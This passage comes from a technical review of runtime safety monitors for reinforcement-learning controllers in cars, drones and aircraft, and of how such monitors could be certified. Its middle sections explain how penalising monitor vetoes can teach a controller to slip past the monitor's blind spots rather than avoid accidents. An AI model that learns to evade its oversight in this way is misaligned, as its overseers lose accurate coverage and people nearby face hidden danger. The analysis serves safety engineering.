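Examples of dangerous situations can also become scarce in the training data as the controller improves and stops encountering them. For this reason, the method in *FAITH* (2026) keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations. However, it trains the filter as well as the controller, and the paper acknowledges that the learned filter provides no guarantee in service. Engineers can retrain the controller freely only while the monitor stays the same, because they have to verify the monitor again each time it changes.

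### What a penalty for vetoes teaches

Training a controller under a monitor often reduces the number of interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports fewer corrections as a controller learned to drive a simulated drifting car. The choice of training algorithm also matters. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to stabilise pendulums and drones while choosing how long to hold each command. Each override reduced the reward by 100 points. Controllers trained with one algorithm ended with no interventions on any test system. Those trained with another, which was tried only on a pendulum, either issued commands as often as possible or kept being overridden.

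A fall in the number of vetoes is reassuring only if the monitor catches nearly every danger. Penalizing vetoes teaches the controller to avoid vetoes, not necessarily accidents. Suppose a controller gets into 100 dangerous situations and the monitor stops 90. If training eliminates exactly those 90, the monitor misses all ten that remain. There are as many accidents as before, but the monitor's coverage has fallen from 90 per cent to zero. An engineer who still assumed 90 per cent coverage would expect one accident from the remaining situations instead of ten.

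The loss of coverage could get worse if unsafe behaviour that the monitor misses also earns a higher reward. For instance, a monitor that can't detect thin poles would not stop a controller from learning a shortcut that passes dangerously close to them. Training involves a huge number of tries, so the controller may well find such a gap if it exists. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alarms would make the loss of coverage worse, but leave the question to future research. It makes sense to base penalties on vetoes and also on actual collisions and near misses, which a simulator can measure exactly.

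### What a certifier would need

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) works out how a neural controller behind a barrier filter might satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. The criteria largely assume that engineers can verify the controller and the vehicle directly. With a filter, they verify fewer properties of the controller and the vehicle, but also verify properties of the filter.

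Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions, and they conclude that an argument based on the filter can satisfy it. Criterion 14.3.3 requires developers to evaluate the software for any contribution to hazards, and the argument works only for the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. For example, a filter that enforces a geofence does not rule out the network wasting so much fuel that the aircraft has to make a forced landing.

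Their main claim is that the control system remains safe even when the network proposes an unsafe command. To support it, engineers have to show that:

- every command from the network passes through the filter;
- the filter's algorithm finds an answer in time;
- the barrier functions correctly represent the safety constraints, and the filter can satisfy all of them at once;
- faults in the hardware and software cannot defeat the design.

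The barrier functions need the most evidence. An authority has to approve the constraints, and experts have to review the mathematics. Engineers also need a vehicle model checked against a more detailed simulation, limits on disturbances such as wind, known delays in the control loop, and tests of unusual cases. Most of this evidence concerns the vehicle and the filter, so it doesn't have to change when the network does. The paper describes how to build the safety case but does not report certifying an actual aircraft.

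A certifier would also need to know which evidence remains valid after a learning controller is retrained. The table applies the results above to this question.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Safety constraints, plant model, barrier functions and filter software | Still valid if the plant and its operating conditions are the same |
| Tests of the fallback | Still valid if they covered every state in which a controller could trigger it |
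| Error bounds for the state estimate | Still valid only if they hold for any manoeuvre the new controller might make |
| Response times on shared hardware | Repeat, because a larger network may delay the monitor |
| Measured coverage and false-veto rate | Repeat, because the new controller may produce different situations |
| Safety against hazards outside the constraints | Needs new evidence about the network itself |

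The easy upgrades that ASTM's standard allows are reasonable where proofs about the monitor and fallback cover all the serious hazards. Where the safety argument relies on measured coverage, the manufacturer should at least replay a fixed library of scenarios with the old and new controllers, as Terrosi and colleagues did, and compare the accidents that the monitor fails to prevent. The library also needs new scenarios from time to time, or successive versions of the controller may improve only on the old ones.

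A controller that keeps learning in service leaves no time for such tests between versions. That might be acceptable for a drone over empty land, if a sound geofence monitor and a reliable fallback cover everything that could cause serious harm. For a car in a city, it would be safer to freeze the network, retrain it in batches, and test each new version together with the monitor before release.
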